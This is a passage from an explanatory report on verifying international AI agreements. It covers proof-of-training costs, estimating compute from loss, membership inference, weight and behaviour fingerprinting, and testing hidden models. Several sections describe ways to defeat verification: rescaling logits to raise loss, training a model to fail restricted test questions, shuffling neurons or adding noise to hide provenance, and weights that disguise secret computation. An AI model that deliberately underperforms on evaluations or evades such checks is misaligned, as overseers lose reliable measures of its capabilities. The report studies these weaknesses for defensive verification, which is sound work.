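on one chip. That is 2.9 billion chip-hours, or about 140 times the training run.

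**Proving a random sample.** Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed. Their proof of a full step covers a slice of only 2,048 tokens and takes 1,024 chips about seven hours, even though it checks only a sample of the numbers in each matrix product. Under the assumptions above, one training step contains about 7,600 such slices. Proving all the slices in that one step would take more than twice as much computing as the whole training run, so the verifier would have to pick individual slices to check. Checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of catching a run in which 1% of slices were false.

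Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper mix of 10 full proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, most of which check a single operation. This mix would cost $326,000, but each smaller proof would detect errors only in the part it covers.

A machine that re-runs a sample of 300 of the million training steps repeats 0.03% of the training. This assumes that it has the exact weights from the start of each sampled step and can reproduce the results exactly.

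| Method | H100-hours | Compared with training | Time on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove every step in integers | 2.9 billion | 140 times | 330 years |
| Prove 300 slices in floating point | 2.2 million | 10% | 88 days |
| Prove the cheaper mix | 163,000 | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Re-run 300 steps | 6,400 | 0.03% | 6 hours |

Nobody has proved a training step of a model this large, so the first three rows are rough estimates. The FlashProve speed is for inference on short texts, and the estimate leaves out proving the weight updates and merging the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their assumed proving speed, a million equations per second per chip, may be optimistic. But the rows are far enough apart that a fivefold error in any one of them would not change their order.

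### 500,000 times or a few per cent?

Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote this figure as an overhead for training and contrast it with their own estimate of 2–10%, but the two figures measure different things.

Baker and colleagues based theirs on inference. They treated zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to prove one token, and compared it with an ordinary run of the same model that produced 668 tokens per second:

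803 × 668 ≈ 536,000.

But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, which reduces the ratio to about 260. Xia and colleagues measured similar slowdowns of 249 and 341 times for one layer of a smaller model.

The 2–10% overhead is mainly the slowdown from making training repeatable and hashing its intermediate values. It includes the less compute-intensive mix of proofs but leaves almost the entire run unproved. An H100 takes about ten seconds to train on one slice of 2,048 tokens, while fully proving that slice takes about 26 million chip-seconds. A full proof's overhead per token is therefore about 2.6 million times, even higher than Baker's figure. The total stays low because the prover would fully prove only 10 of the run's 7.6 billion slices.

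### Which cost would decide

For the prover, a 2–10% slowdown would add one to five days to a 54-day run. If the rival accepts the same rule, neither side falls behind. But the real slowdown could be higher. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later re-runs samples in secure hardware. Its developers measured 11–36% overhead.

The verifier needs little computing power. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that an ordinary processor can check an 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds. Solberg's verifier needs 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. VeriLoRA's verifier took up to 47 seconds per step in Xia's tests, but even at that rate it could check 300 steps in four hours. The verifier would probably spend far more on network monitoring devices and inspectors than on computing.

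Storage is cheap only if the prover can delete old weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that keeping the weights from 100 steps costs about $50,000 a year. At that rate, keeping the weights from all million steps would cost $500 million a year. Keeping one copy per 100 steps would cost $5 million a year, but the prover would have to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach a challenged one. For 300 challenges, this would add 1.5% to the training compute. Storing the running averages that the update rule needs would take up more space.

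Delay is a more serious problem. Proving 300 slices on 1,024 chips takes longer than the training run itself, and a cheater could use its model in the meantime. Using all 16,384 training chips would shorten the delay to five or six days but stop other work on them. The verifier would also have to monitor the proving chips, which a cheater could otherwise use for a banned training run.

A state that had to prove every step would probably refuse because of the cost alone, since it would need about 140 proving chips for each training chip to keep up. If it had to prove only a sample, cost is unlikely to be the reason it refuses. Proving 300 slices costs about $4.3 million. Re-running 300 steps costs about $13,000, but the state would have to load its weights into a machine that the verifier also has to trust. The difference is a small price for protecting a leading model, so a state would more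 likely object to the delay or to the slowdown in training.

### Would faster hardware help?

Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs and programs that speed up proofs. Only three had been tested on neural networks, all image-recognition networks much simpler than a large language model. Nine mainly speed up two operations that matter most in older kinds of proof, while proofs for large language models rely on sumcheck and lookups.

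Speeding up one operation also has limited value. If an operation takes a share s of the proving time and becomes a times as fast, the whole proof becomes

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/a)

times as fast. Opening commitments took 26% of VeriLoRA's time for the longer text, so even instant openings would make the proof only 1.35 times as fast. In one of the reviewed systems, making sumcheck eight times as fast made the whole proof at most 1.6 times as fast. Software changes can disappoint too. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that partly cancelled each other out, and the proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

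A program called TensorZKP uses the matrix circuits of existing AI chips and runs 36 times as fast as ordinary proof software on such chips. If FlashProve could be sped up by the same factor, proving every step would still take about four times as much computing as training. Specialised chips might do better, but proof methods change so quickly that a chip could be obsolete before it ships.

Changing the arithmetic could speed up these proofs far more than changing the chips. At FlashProve's speed, an integer proof of one slice would take a single H100 about 25 minutes, compared with about 7,200 chip-hours for the floating-point proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that H100s already support 8-bit integer training, but no leading model uses it for all of its pre-training. Nobody yet knows whether integers would preserve the quality of such a model. A version of sumcheck that tolerates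 small rounding errors might instead reduce the computation needed for floating-point proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so securely.

Reducing the computation needed for proofs would not prevent every form of cheating. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the prover keeps a model's declared size but chooses weights that reduce its calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the declared calculation gives the same result. A state could claim that its chips were running such a model when they were actually being used for secret training.

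## What do finished weights reveal about how they were made?

Training transcripts and proofs of training work only if the prover kept records during the run. If a state trained a model before any agreement existed, or claims to have lost the transcript, an inspector may have only the finished weights, or only permission to prompt the model.

An inspector who holds the weights can read the number of parameters and most of the architecture directly from the shapes of the matrices, and can run the model on any text to get the probability it assigns to each token. An inspector who can only send prompts sees replies and sometimes probabilities. Both have to infer the training compute, data and procedure.

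### From loss to compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives the compute of a run, and an inspector who has counted the parameters, P, lacks only the number of tokens, D. A scaling law can supply it. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from P and D. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a famous one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. It describes the methods of that time and is now mainly of historical interest:

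L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ P^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

Suppose an inspector counts 70 billion parameters and measures a loss of 1.937 on the kind of text used for the formula. The parameter term is about 0.083, which leaves 0.164 for the data term. Solving for D gives about 1.4 trillion tokens, so

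C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Chinchilla really had that many parameters and training tokens. But if the measured loss were 0.03 lower, the compute estimate would double to 1.2 × 10^24, and a lawful run would look like a violation of the draft treaty's limit. The estimate depends even more on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* and got different constants. With theirs, a loss of 1.937 implies about six times as much compute as with the original ones.

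Even a perfect fit between loss and compute would describe only one way of training. A developer with a better architecture or cleaner data reaches the same loss with less compute, so the inspector's estimate is too high. Distillation also makes the estimate too high, because the small model benefits from compute used to train the larger one. If a run started from existing weights, the loss reflects the compute of both runs, and the inspector can't tell how much each one used.

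OpenAI's recent models illustrate the difficulty. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed 13 of them for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend.

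A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI applied two years of delayed research at once and then scaled up its training. If so, better methods and more compute both lowered the loss, and the loss curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Perplexity as a limit

An agreement could instead limit the loss itself. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99. That is a perplexity of 2.7, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

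On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, with perplexity as the suggested measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

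A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a limit on compute, because better algorithms would not loosen it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, since it lets a developer get more capability out of a permitted amount of compute.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number through their choice of training setup or test format, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. It also gives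 some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by this index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices show no break in trend when OpenAI's loss recently began to fall faster. METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss does not measure.

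A model's loss per token also depends on how it splits text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 225. A model that predicts the same passage equally well overall but splits it into 300 tokens has a loss of only 0.75 per token. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It adds that OpenAI itself describes its test set as small.

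Each company now measures loss on its own private code, so rivals can compare trends in loss but not the values themselves. For a treaty, each state could write new passages, keep them secret until the prover has committed to its weights, and then score the model by loss per byte instead of per token. A proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* could then establish the model's loss on those passages.

The verifier would still have to rule out deliberately poor performance, because a prover subject to a limit benefits from a high loss. A prover could halve the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. This would flatten the probabilities and usually raise the loss, while leaving the most likely token unchanged. An inspector with the weights can reverse this by rescaling the scores, but further training could weaken a model in ways that are harder to undo. Later training also changes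 the loss, so the verifier needs the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and evidence that the finished model came from that checkpoint.

### Did the model learn from a particular text?

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text and flags the text if the loss is unusually low. Choi and colleagues could look for a jump in memorisation between two checkpoints, but an inspector with only the finished model can measure only the memorisation that remains at the end of training.

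The finished weights of a large model usually reveal very little about whether a particular text was in its training data. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests for this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. These models had been trained on a vast amount of text, with only about one pass through it. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger method that compares the model with many similar ones, some trained with the text and some without. In practical settings, the probability that their test ranked a random training text above a random unseen one stayed below 70%, where guessing gives 50%. A rival state could hardly train such comparison models without knowing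 most of the prover's data.

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts a model trained on and 5% of those it did not (invented figures). A flag on one text is weak evidence, but among 1,000 texts, the inspector would expect about 100 flags if the model trained on them all and 50 if it trained on none. If the flags are independent, chance would typically move the lower count by only about seven either way, so the inspector could easily tell the two cases apart.

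In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) combined many membership tests and distinguished training sets from unseen sets in parts of the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. They reported no false positives at a threshold of p < 0.1, but that threshold allows false positives for up to one in ten unseen datasets, far too many for an accusation between states.

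The comparison also works only if the suspect texts and the unseen texts are alike in every other way. Researchers often violated this condition by using older Wikipedia articles as training texts and newer ones as unseen texts, so a test could succeed by recognising the date. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, demonstrated this problem by building tests that never consulted the model but still did better than published membership tests on common test sets.

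The same mistake could produce a false accusation. If an inspector compared a restricted set of older pathogen papers with newer papers, the model might predict the older ones better simply because textbooks and reviews had repeated their contents. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser usually can't calculate the rate of false alarms, because that would require knowing how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the data.

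Planted random strings, called canaries, avoid this problem. The owner of a restricted dataset could generate 1,000 random strings, put one in the dataset and keep the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the planted string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability in the set. With three independent canaries, the chance that all three rank first in their sets is one in a billion.

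Such a result would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the dataset or on something copied from it, though it would not show how the data got into the training set. The owner has to plant the strings before the theft or leak. A careful thief could remove them or paraphrase the documents, so a model that passes the test may still have learned from the data.

Most of these tests need the model's output probabilities. If an inspector sees only the model's replies, the best available evidence is a reply that reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, and a filter could block such a reply.

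### Traces of the training procedure

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, leaves the clearest trace of how the weights were processed. A common 4-bit format divides the weights into small blocks and allows at most 16 different values in each. That limit still shows after the file is converted back to 16 bits, whereas an ordinary block of 64 weights usually contains dozens of different values. The pattern shows that the weights were once stored in a 4-bit format, but adding a little noise would hide it.

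Reinforcement learning can also leave a pattern that is visible to anyone with copies of the model from before and after that training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the stored weights, while training on example answers changed most of them. Rounding probably explains part of this. For weights near 0.02, a common 16-bit format can store only multiples of about 0.00012, so a smaller correction may leave the stored number unchanged. A state could disguise the pattern by randomly changing the last digit of many weights, which would take almost no compute.

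Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, looked for subtler differences in over 110 pairs of open models. They broke each weight matrix down into directions and measured how strongly it stretches its input along each one. Comparing these directions distinguished models that shared a base but differed in their kind of post-training (any training after pre-training) or in how much data they had trained on. The paper also cites research showing that LoRA fine-tuning adds strong new directions that the original model lacks, while reinforcement learning mostly makes its changes outside the original model's main directions.

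An inspector using this method would need to compare the suspect model with related models whose history is known. A state's secret model may have no related models that outsiders can examine. The model pairs also came from ordinary public releases, whose developers had little reason to disguise how they trained them.

There is less evidence about identifying the optimiser, the rule used to update the weights during training. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), from Kimi K2's developer Moonshot, compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW. Throughout training, the weight matrices trained with Muon had their strength spread more evenly across directions. The researchers already knew which optimiser each run used, so the comparison gives no error rate for identifying the optimiser behind an unfamiliar model.

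No published test appears to take a single unfamiliar model and determine, with a known error rate, its optimiser, the number of training steps or the share of those steps that used reinforcement learning. Checking compliance with a rule that limits reinforcement learning to an agreed share of steps therefore requires evidence beyond the weights.

### Accusation or question

An accusation between states needs a known and very low false-alarm rate, and the accused state or a joint secretariat must be able to reproduce the evidence. Few of these inferences meet both requirements.

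| Finding | What it could support |
|---|---|
| The committed file has more parameters than the state declared | An accusation of a false declaration |
| The model ranks several secret canaries first | An accusation that it learned from the restricted data or a copy |
| Dataset inference flags a set whose unseen half the owner chose at random in advance | An accusation, if the threshold is far stricter than p < 0.1 |
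| A membership test flags a single document | A question at most |
| The loss is lower than the declared compute would explain | A question about methods, distillation and earlier runs |
| The weights resemble those of models trained with reinforcement learning | A question about the training procedure |

A question can still be useful if the agreement obliges the prover to answer it. In Cankaya's proposed series of steps, an unexplained loss could justify a request for checkpoints or the records of an earlier model. If the prover replied that it had a more efficient training method, it could demonstrate the method on a small run in a secure room, and only the resulting loss would leave the room.

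## Can a copied, merged or distilled model be traced to its source?

A model's weights can be strong evidence that it descends from another model, though they are weak evidence of how much compute or data went into it. If a state retrains a model restricted by an agreement and declares the result as a new model, the declaration is false, and so is any compute figure that leaves out the original training run. Comparing the two models' weights could reveal this. Such comparisons could also show that a model contains stolen weights, or that it is a variant of one that has already passed its safety tests.

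A model derived from another retains traces of it because training starts from random numbers. Two developers who start separately end up with very different weights, even if they use the same architecture, while further training usually changes existing weights only slightly. A match between two models does not show which came first, and both may descend from a third. Dated commitments can establish the order, but proving theft requires other evidence.

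### Comparing weights

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between two models' weights, with each model's weights treated as one long list of numbers. The score is 1 if the lists are identical or differ only in scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a score of 0.998 between the open model Mistral 7B and a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

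Reordering a model's neurons can hide this similarity without changing any of its answers. Suppose one of its matrices has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping two neurons gives (0, 1) and (3, 0), and a matching swap in the next layer leaves the model's output as it was. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is now zero:

3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0.

The singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions, are still 3 and 1.

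Chen and colleagues combine the singular values of each matrix into one number, here √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. They calculate this number for every layer and correlate the two models' curves. They tested 57 pairs of models, as well as copies with a little noise added. The 20 pairs that shared a base model all scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above 0.930. Scores in the middle of the range are less reliable, since the noise reduced the score of two Gemma models of different sizes from 0.62 to 0.03.

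Subspace alignment, which compares the main directions of two models, shows how far related models have diverged. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.82 against its instruction-tuned version, but Qwen3-4B scored only 0.18 against a version trained for reasoning, so a low score does not show that two models are unrelated.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines four ways of comparing models' weights. It reads 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB and takes about two minutes. It made no errors in a test with 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs of models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48, because it cannot yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

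### Comparing internal representations

An examiner who can run the suspect model and read its activations can compare how it and the possible source model process the same texts. REEF, a well-known method of this kind, measures whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with this approach. First, with only 200 texts and thousands of activations for each, the usual formula gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. Second, although a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, separately trained language models still scored 0.61–0.80, probably because they had learned from similar text. At the usual threshold of 0.5, REEF classed all 672 unrelated pairs in the paper's test as related.

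Tang and colleagues instead measure how much each layer changes the activations. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 5), the change has length 1 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is

1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

Reordering the neurons gives (4, 3) and (5, 3), and the result is still 0.2. The full fingerprint also records how this number differs from one layer to the next and how far the activations have moved from their starting point.

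The researchers compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Their method classified every pair correctly using a similarity threshold of 0.5. They also trained two models to evade it. An attacker who knew the method but not the verifier's texts could reduce the similarity almost to −1 on its own texts, but the similarity stayed above 0.5 on the verifier's texts. The verifier therefore needs new, secret texts for each model.

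Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by the direction in which its activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. The method matched all 76 derived models in their test to the right family. Removing a model's safeguards lowered the similarity score to about 0.5, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. Such a drop could alert a verifier that a state had tampered with an approved model.

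### Comparing answers

If the examiner can only send prompts, the best evidence is often a shared mistake. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those that meet four conditions:

- The source model gets the question wrong.
- It usually picks the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order.
- It prefers that answer to the alternatives by a clear margin.
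- An unrelated model rarely picks the same answer.

They then put the 40 best questions to the suspect, each in four different orders. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model to 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller (32 against 21).

Separately trained models share misconceptions, so the error rate has to be measured in experiments. It can't be calculated by assuming that unrelated models guess at random among four options, which would put the chance of 39 matches at about 1 in 10^22. Zhang and colleagues tested 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, the method detected 88% of the related ones. In a second test, they varied the instructions and settings under which the models answered, and the detection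 rate was 94%. Neither test included a developer who recognised the questions and changed the answers.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for unusual prompts that make the source model assign nearly equal probability to two words, then check whether the suspect model favours the same word. They tested about 700 derived models and reported almost no false positives. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method on their own set of models, it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. An inspectorate would therefore have to measure error rates itself, on models and settings like those it expects to examine.

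### Marks planted in advance

An owner can also train a model to give secret answers to secret questions. Suppose a hash picks each answer from a list of 256 words, and there are five questions. An unrelated model would give all five answers with a probability of

(1/256)^5 ≈ 1 in a trillion.

The owner has to commit to the questions and answers before releasing the model. Otherwise, the owner could search for odd questions that the suspect model already answers in a particular way and present them as its mark. The published scheme Chain & Hash uses hashes to prevent such forgeries.

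Planted marks often fade when someone modifies the model. In a test by Xu and Sheng on 48 derived models, Chain & Hash recovered the secret answers 58% of the time and an earlier scheme 52%. A match is strong evidence that a model was copied, but a missing mark is not strong evidence that it wasn't, so planted marks are most useful to a state that fears theft and wants an extra way to detect it.

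| Method | Access to the suspect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Weights | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | No errors |
| Singular values (Chen and colleagues) | Weights | 20 pairs with a shared base, 37 without | No overlap in scores |
| Layer-by-layer changes (Tang and colleagues) | Activations | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | No errors |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Text replies | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 88% detected, with 1% false alarms |
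| Planted marks (Xu and Sheng) | Text replies | 48 derived models | 52–58% detected |

Even if 107 independent pairs produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. But the pairs in these tests are not independent, because the same few model families appear in many of them.

### Fine-tuning, merging and pruning

Ordinary fine-tuning barely hides a model's origin. Tang and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and found that its weights had a similarity of 0.9996 to the originals after further training on 1.8 billion tokens. After 700 billion tokens, the similarity had fallen to 0.51, still far above the average of 0.03 for unrelated models. A separate measure that they developed stayed above 0.999 in both cases.

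Pruning removes part of a model. When developers cut Llama 2 from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion, the weight similarity fell to 0.02, no higher than for an unrelated model, but the measure of layer-by-layer changes still gave 0.88. A pruned model is easier to trace if the pruning only set small weights to zero. Chen and colleagues' comparison of singular values still gave 1.000 after this kind of pruning removed 30% of the weights.

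Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average, and an examiner can sometimes recover the proportions. For example, suppose two weights have the values (2.1, 1.0) in parent model A, (2.0, 1.2) in parent model B and (2.06, 1.08) in the merged model. Subtracting B from the merged model gives (0.06, −0.12), and subtracting B from A gives (0.1, −0.2). The first result is 0.6 times the second, so the merged model is 60% A and 40% B.

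Bin Adil and Aamir applied this method to Monarch-7B and recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for its three parent models, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its developer had published. Their tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The examiner also has to include the right parents among the candidates. If a state merged a stolen model with a secret one of its own, the calculation could give misleading proportions.

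Fingerprints that survive ordinary changes like these have still failed against deliberate attempts to remove them. A match can therefore support an accusation, but a missing match does little to clear a state. To clear itself, the state would need a training transcript that starts from random weights.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

A distilled model (the student) inherits some of the behaviour of the model it learned from (the teacher) but none of its weights, so comparing weights can only identify the model that the student started from. For example, DeepSeek made one of its small models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from its own, much larger model R1. Chen and colleagues' singular-value measure gives a similarity of 0.999 between the student and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which correctly identifies the starting model but provides no evidence about R1.

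Zhang et al. and Tang et al. both include distilled models in their tests, but they count each one as a relative of the base model the student started from. Their high detection rates therefore do not show that either method can identify the teacher.

Comparing two models' answers could in principle show that the student repeats its teacher's unusual mistakes. But the internet contains a lot of text written by AI models, so a model can pick up another model's habits without its developer intending it. For example, some models from OpenAI's competitors have called themselves ChatGPT, but this may only be because their training data included many ChatGPT conversations found online.

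Public accusations of distillation have therefore relied mainly on records of who used the teacher. After OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen accounts they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. In February 2026 Anthropic, citing internet addresses and data about the requests, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such records can show that someone collected the text, but not that a particular model learned from it. They also come from the accuser, and a rival state has no way to check that they are genuine.

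A watermark in the teacher's outputs could help show that a student was trained on them. The teacher slightly favours certain words, chosen anew at each position using a secret key, and a student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected this in open models even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The chance of so strong a result in a model not trained on watermarked text was below 1 in 100,000. The teacher's owner has to add the watermark before the student's developer collects the text, and paraphrasing the text would weaken the watermark.

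### How unlikely is a false match?

Most fingerprints give a similarity score but not the probability that unrelated models would score that high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability directly in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so if two models were trained separately, shuffling the neurons of one should not systematically change its similarity to the other. The verifier makes 999 shuffled copies of one model and compares each with the second model. If the unshuffled original is more similar to the second model than all 999 copies are, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

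The researchers tested 210 pairs of open models and identified every pair that was not independent. Someone who copied a model could defeat the basic test by shuffling the copy's neurons. The researchers therefore developed a second version that first matches up the two models' neurons, but unlike the basic test, it doesn't give an exact probability.

The order of the training data can provide similar evidence when the examiner cannot see the suspect model's weights. Because memorisation fades during training, a model tends to retain the latest texts best. Suppose the owner shuffled eight texts at random before training, and the suspect model's memorisation of them increases in exactly that order. An independently trained model would match the order with a probability of 1 in 40,320 (8!). *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) tests for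 this kind of correlation across many training texts, using more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less.

This method would suit a state that kept a training transcript. If the state had calculated the order of its training data from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, it could show that it had not invented the order afterwards. But it would have to use some of its training texts as prompts, and the suspect model's operator would see them unless the test ran on an isolated machine.

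*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for tracing a model that may have several ancestors. The procedure tests whether one candidate is significantly closer to the suspect model than the rest. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and tests the others again, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out. With enough prompts, the list has at least a 95% probability of containing every true ancestor among the candidates. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the procedure found both 96% of the time, and its lists contained 2.1 models on average.

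The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the procedure could still list an unrelated model that resembles the suspect because both learned from similar data. This makes the procedure better suited to deciding which models to investigate than to proving a violation.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely each layer's attention weights were spread around their average. Across layers, the two models' measurements had a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the unrelated pairs of models in the group's analysis scored only about 0.3–0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis later disappeared from the internet.

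Chen and colleagues have since applied a similar measure to 27 pairs of unrelated models. Five pairs scored at least 0.927, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at 0.952. If about one unrelated pair in five scores that high, Pangu's score is weak evidence of copying. It doesn't rule out copying either, because although the 20 pairs that shared a base model all scored at least 0.997, much heavier retraining might have lowered their scores. Independence tests on the weights would be more informative, and Huawei could answer the accusation most directly with a valid training transcript.

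An agreement could prevent much such argument by fixing the measure, the threshold and the set of unrelated comparison models before anyone makes an accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir still use the Pangu measure, but they combine it with three others and publish the scores of unrelated pairs with each result.

### Checking a fingerprint without seeing the weights

A state accused of copying may refuse to hand over its weights even if it is innocent. It could instead commit to them and give a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the fingerprint correctly. Comparing weights takes little computation. Bin Adil and Aamir sample about half a million weights from each matrix, so comparing the samples for a model with 224 matrices takes roughly 120 million multiplications, whereas running a 7-billion-parameter model on a single token takes about 7 billion.

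This works if the reference model is public. If a state suspects that its rival has stolen a secret model, neither side will want to show its weights to the other. Xu and Sheng suggest publishing a short hash designed so that similar fingerprints give similar hashes. Each bit records which side of a random plane the fingerprint lies on. For two fingerprints separated by an angle θ, the expected number of differing bits in a 512-bit hash is

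512 × θ ÷ 180°.

Each state would reveal only 512 bits about its model, with a proof that it had calculated them from the committed weights. Unrelated fingerprints are at about 90° to each other, so about 256 of the bits would differ. Fingerprints with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are at about 26°, so only about 74 would differ.

Xu and Sheng have not built the proof, and they say scaling it to large models is an engineering challenge. The two states should choose the prompts and random planes together after committing to their weights. The verifier would also need evidence that the committed file is the model the state uses.

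## Can a rival test a model it is not allowed to see?

A fingerprint can show where a model came from, but not what it can do. If an agreement sets a maximum score on questions about weapons, the verifier has to test the model on those questions, while the verifier wants to keep the questions secret and the model's owner wants to keep the model secret.

The prover hides its weights, and the verifier also hides its questions because a prover that knew them could train the model to give the answers it wanted. Companies usually want high scores, so Google DeepMind is concerned about benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions. A state subject to a limit, however, would want a low score and could teach its model to fail exactly those questions. Some of the questions may also be classified, since a good question about building a weapon can reveal what its author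 knows.

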